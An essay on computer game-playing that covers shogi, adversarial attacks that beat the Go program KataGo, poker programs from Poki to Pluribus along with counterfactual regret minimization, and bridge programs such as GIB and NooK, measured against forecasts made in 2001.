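Shogi also lacked Go's worst problem, the difficulty of evaluating a position, because its pieces differ in value and counting them gives an evaluation function a reasonable start. Programmers kept alpha-beta search and improved the evaluation function by having programs learn its weights from recorded games, much as Buro had done for Othello. On 30 March 2013 the program Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, who became the first active player of full professional rank to lose a public game to a computer on even terms.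 The following year, Schaeffer and his co-authors rated shogi programs "strong professional", two grades below superhuman.

On 1 April and 20 May 2017, Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. Two games alone are weak evidence. That December, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that could also learn chess and shogi, had beaten that year's champion shogi program, Elmo, by 90 games to 8 with two draws. Shogi programs had reached championship level about 16 years after the 2001 article. The forecast of "a few decades" was too long, though by less than the forecast of "many decades" for Go.

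### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best human players now need a handicap against the best Go programs. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the open-source program KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. This gave him a lead of about 17 points at the start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The result was still a surprise. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that KataGo had dominated earlier games against professionals at the same handicap, and that most observers thought even one win would be a good result for Shin.

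Much weaker players can beat KataGo without a handicap if they know how. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations a move (64 are enough for superhuman play).

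The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several top programs without a computer's help. The method also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, among other programs listed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

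Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and found attacks that beat each one. KataGo's developers had added positions with such rings to its training. This stopped the original adversary from winning, but a retrained one won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move. The researchers then alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used for the defender, still won 81 percent of games when the defender ran 512 simulations a move. Deeper search helped against this adversary, whose win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 simulations, but another attacker won 42 percent of games even at 65,536.

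Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, a different type of neural network, and the attack still worked. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits their shared mistakes.

KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it reliably beats the best people in ordinary play, but this does not guarantee that it has no losing habits. Researchers have proofs that give such a guarantee for checkers and Othello, but not for Go on the full board. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that even in Connect Four, a solved game, a program trained by AlphaZero's method played strongly but made decisive mistakes.

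## Poker and bridge, where cards are hidden

Poker and bridge players have few choices at each turn. A poker player facing a bet can fold, call or raise, and a bridge player never holds more than 13 cards. These games are hard for alpha-beta search for a different reason than Go is. The cards are hidden, so a good move depends partly on what the opponent will infer from it.

### Why ordinary search fails

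Suppose the pot holds 100 chips. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and the opponent can't tell which. The bettor can bet 100 chips or check. After a check, both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 100 chips.

Let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 200 chips against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 100 against a winner. The opponent is therefore indifferent between calling and folding when

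200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 0

which gives *b* = 1/3. Since the bettor bets with every winner, one bet in three is a bluff if the bettor also bets with half the losers.

| Bets with losing hands | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 50 |
| Half the time | Either | 75 |
| Always | Call | 50 |

The opponent should call half the time, so that a bluff wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

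Alpha-beta search does not find this mixture. Against an opponent who calls half the time, bluffing with a losing hand and checking it both gain zero on average, so comparing the two scores gives a program no basis for mixing them. If it always bluffs, an observant opponent will start calling every time, and the program's average gain will fall from 75 to 50. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against someone who picks at random, but it loses once the opponent switches to paper. They call ordinary search "fundamentally broken" in such games because the value of a position depends on the searching player's strategy.

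### Two approaches to poker in 2001

Alberta's program Poki played Texas hold'em, a game with four rounds of betting in which each player has two private cards and all players share up to five face-up cards. Poki weighted each hand an opponent might hold by how likely that opponent was to have bet as they did with it. A neural network adjusted the weights using the opponent's betting in earlier hands. Schaeffer wrote in the 2001 article that among players who knew the fundamentals equally well, modelling opponents accurately could matter more than "any other strategic principle".

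Poki won consistently on an internet server, but players there used fictitious money, so Schaeffer was reluctant to draw conclusions about casino poker. He was even more sceptical of Orac, which the professional Mike Caro wrote on an Apple II computer in 1984. Caro reported that it held its own in short exhibitions against leading players and beat him most of the time in private. Schaeffer thought it very unlikely that Orac was that good, because nobody had documented the program properly or checked whether its results came from luck.

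The article gave one sentence to the alternative of computing an "optimal" (equilibrium) strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the two take turns as dealer, and doesn't need a model of the opponent. The difficulty was the size of the game. According to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, whose 1997 paper Schaeffer cited, doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

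Schaeffer soon worked on this second approach himself. In 2003 he and six Alberta colleagues solved simplified versions of two-player limit hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed. Bowling and colleagues, also mostly from Alberta, call the result the first competitive poker program.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

The method that made much larger games manageable also came from Alberta, though Schaeffer was not one of its authors. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, had a program play against itself and keep a record of what it should have done. The basic method has five steps:

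1. **Start at random.** In every situation that a player can tell apart, by their own cards and the betting so far, give each action the same probability.
2. **Measure regret.** For each action, calculate how much more it would have won than the current strategy did on average.
3. **Weight it and add it up.** Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead to this situation, and add the result to a running total for that action.
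4. **Update the strategy.** In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals and drop the rest. If no total is positive, choose at random again.
5. **Average.** After many rounds, take the average of all the strategies played.

The table applies these steps to the bluffing example.

| Round | Bets with winners | Bluffs with losers | Opponent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
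| 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 67% | 0% |

In round 1, half of all bets are bluffs, so a call would win 50 chips on average. In round 2, the opponent therefore always calls. Bluffs now lose 100 chips each, so the bettor stops bluffing. The opponent then learns to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages move towards the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with half the losing hands and the opponent calls half the time.

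Real poker was still too large to solve, so researchers solved an abstraction, a smaller game in which the program treats similar hands as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues solved abstractions with up to 10^12 states, a hundred times more than earlier methods allowed.

### Two-player limit hold'em

Polaris, the Alberta group's next program, used strategies computed in this way. In July 2007 it played four matches against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Each match ran in two rooms with the same cards, but with the human and the program in opposite seats, so that both sides had equally good cards overall. Polaris won one match, drew one and lost two.

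It did better in 2008 against a team of seven professionals, winning three matches, losing two and drawing one. In the third live match, the result from one room alone would have been misleading. Mark Newhouse finished $251,500 ahead, but his teammate IJay Palansky, playing the other side of the same deals, finished $307,500 behind, leaving the pair down $56,000 (University of Alberta, 2008).

*U of A computer wins poker competition*, by Ho, quotes Michael Bowling, who led the team, as saying there was "no question" that Polaris was at the level of the best people. The score alone doesn't support that much confidence. Polaris won by about 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per hand. The standard error, estimated from the spread of results in each match, is about 34 thousandths, so an equal opponent could easily have lost by that much.

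*Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016), a thesis by one of Polaris's developers, provides better evidence. Because the team knew Polaris's exact strategy, Johanson could calculate how it would have done with every other hand it might have held during the same betting. This removed much of the luck from the results. By this measure, Polaris was ahead by a statistically significant margin in three of the four 2007 matches, including two it had not won at the table, and in three of the five 2008 matches that Johanson could analyse this way.

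Polaris still used opponent modelling. Its only win in 2007 came from a deliberately aggressive strategy that was not an equilibrium. In 2008 it switched among five strategies based on how the opponent had been playing. One was close to an equilibrium, and the other four were more aggressive.

In January 2015 the Alberta group announced Cepheus, which relied on equilibrium play alone. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^17 states, fewer than checkers, but the University of Alberta (2015) explained that the hidden cards make it much harder to solve. Cepheus used CFR+, a faster version of regret minimization invented by the Finnish programmer Oskari Tammelin. CFR+ never lets an action's total fall below zero, so the program returns to a neglected action as soon as that action would be profitable. If nothing else changed in the bluffing example, the bettor would start bluffing again in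 round 5 instead of round 7.

The computation covered the whole game with no abstraction. It took 68.5 days on 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores. The group then calculated that a perfect opponent could win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Cepheus.

This is not quite zero, so the group called the game "essentially" solved and defined the term by what a person could detect in a lifetime. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, or 5,000 thousandths of a big blind, so the standard error of the lifetime average is 5,000/√61,000,000, or about 0.64 thousandths. To be confident of a real advantage at the 95 percent level, a perfect opponent would need an average gain of at least 1.64 times that, about 1.05 thousandths per hand, which is slightly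 more than Cepheus gives away.

### Two-player no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. This raises the number of decision points in the two-player game from about 10^14 to more than 10^160, far too many for the method behind Cepheus. Programs therefore needed a way to search during play that worked with hidden cards.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) described one solution, a program developed at Alberta and two Czech universities. The program looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the values of the positions it reached. These estimates depended on the probability of each hand that either player might hold. Bluffing too often changed those probabilities and therefore the estimates.

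Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, did not need such estimates. It played the early part of a hand from a strategy prepared in advance, then switched to searching when few enough actions remained to search to the end of the hand. In January 2017 it beat four specialists in the two-player game over 120,000 hands.

DeepStack finished its matches a month before Libratus and won by a larger margin, but against weaker opponents. The International Federation of Poker had recruited 33 professionals, many of whom did not specialise in two-player poker. They lost an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, whereas they would have lost 750 by folding every hand. Libratus's win is therefore better evidence that programs had surpassed the best human players at this form of the game.

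### Six-player hold'em

With more than two players, equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee. Each player may follow a different equilibrium, and the combination need not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a point on a circle and tries to be far from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but players who each choose a different arrangement can end up close together.

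They built their program, Pluribus, without the guarantee. It used regret minimization to compute a rough strategy for the whole game in eight days on a single 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. During play it searched for a better strategy, considering between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Beyond the point where the search stopped, it assumed each player could choose among four strategies: the prepared one, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. An unbalanced plan such as constant bluffing therefore scored badly, because an opponent could respond by calling more. Before choosing an action for its actual cards, Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold.

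The table gives each program's margin in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Many professionals aim for a margin of at least 50 against weaker opponents.

| Program | Form of hold'em | Professionals faced | Hands | Program's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2007) | Two-player limit | 2 | 4,000 | −10 |
| Polaris (2008) | Two-player limit | 7 | 6,000 | +33 |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 | 44,852 | +492 |
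| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | 4 | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit | 13 | 10,000 | +48 |

The margin for Pluribus has a standard error of 25, even after a correction for luck. It is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better (*p* = 0.028), but not quite significant in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. A second experiment, in which Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, strengthens the case. Together they lost by 32, with a standard error of 15. Schaeffer had mentioned Ferguson in a 2001 footnote as a former AI researcher who won the main event at the 2000 World Series of Poker.

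The "considerable gap" that Schaeffer saw in 2001 closed in about seven years for two-player limit hold'em, 16 for two-player no-limit and 18 for the six-player game. He gave no date, so this doesn't contradict him. His emphasis on modelling each opponent has held up less well as a guide to beating the best players, since Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not model its opponents' habits.

However, Schaeffer was right that modelling opponents is valuable. A perfect opponent could win 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the 2008 version of Polaris. Cepheus, which played safely, won only 22 thousandths, less than a tenth of that. To exploit an opponent fully, a program must leave the equilibrium, which gives the opponent a chance to exploit it in return. Brown and Sandholm also report that existing methods need far more hands than people do to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

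### Bridge

Bridge players must also cooperate with a partner whose cards are hidden from them. Two pairs first hold an auction, bidding for the right to name the trump suit by promising to win a certain number of tricks. Partners also use their bids to describe their cards to each other, following conventions that the opponents are entitled to know. One member of the winning pair, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table as the "dummy". The other pair defends.

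The commercial bridge programs of the 1990s were poor. Bob Hamman, who won many world championships, said that they "would have to improve to be hopeless". In 1990 another champion, Zia Mahmood, offered £1,000,000 to anyone whose program could beat him.

Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB changed this from 1998. To choose a card, it dealt the unseen cards at random about 50 times and picked the play with the best average score. Maven's Scrabble simulations worked similarly. The method has a flaw when a program solves each sample deal as if all the cards were visible. Suppose one play succeeds 80 percent of the time, while another depends on later guessing which opponent holds a queen. The queen is visible in every sample, so the program always guesses right and scores the second play at 100 percent. At the table the guess would succeed about half the time, so the first play is better.

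GIB still did well in the 1998 Par Contest, which tests how players handle the cards once the bidding is over. It came 12th of 35 leading players, with 11,210 points out of 24,000. Michael Rosenberg won with 16,850. Schaeffer attributed about 6,000 of GIB's lost points to hands where the right strategy combined several possibilities. GIB's weakness in bidding lost it about 6,000 more, because it failed to interpret correctly what the bidding had revealed.

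The same year, GIB played 14 deals against Mahmood and Rosenberg and lost by 6.31 international match points, the scale bridge players use to compare results on the same deal. The match was in doubt until the last hand, and Mahmood was impressed enough to withdraw the prize. Fourteen deals are too few to show that GIB was nearly their equal, since a single deal can change the margin by more than six points. Schaeffer based his description of GIB's card play as world class on the Par Contest.

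For the auction, GIB used a database of 7,400 bidding rules to find plausible bids and predict how the auction would continue after each one. It then simulated the play that followed. Any mistake in the rules carried over into the simulations. If the database contained a bad reply to some bid, GIB would favour that bid because its simulations assumed the opponents would make the bad reply. Schaeffer acknowledged that the bidding needed work but thought GIB "well on the way to becoming a world-class bridge player". He added that Mahmood might eventually have lost the money.

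In March 2022 the French company NukkAI tested its bridge program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. The test consisted of 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, with the champions playing as declarer against a pair of robots, according to the Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*. NooK played the same deals and outscored its human rival in 67 of the 80 sets. It combined neural networks with explicit rules, and Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, stresses that people can follow its reasoning more easily than that of most learning systems.

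The challenge left out the auction. Because the champions were always declarer, it also left out defence, where two players must coordinate without seeing each other's cards. Brown, who had helped build Libratus and Pluribus, objected that bidding was "the hardest part" and that adaptable people make tougher opponents than fixed robots. He concluded that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge" (Fortune, 2022).

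If "world class" means playing the cards as declarer, NooK's result exceeds Schaeffer's outlook. If it means winning a match against champions under the normal rules, the standard he applied to other games, programs had not met his outlook by March 2022, more than 20 years after he wrote. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so Brown's verdict may no longer hold in 2026.
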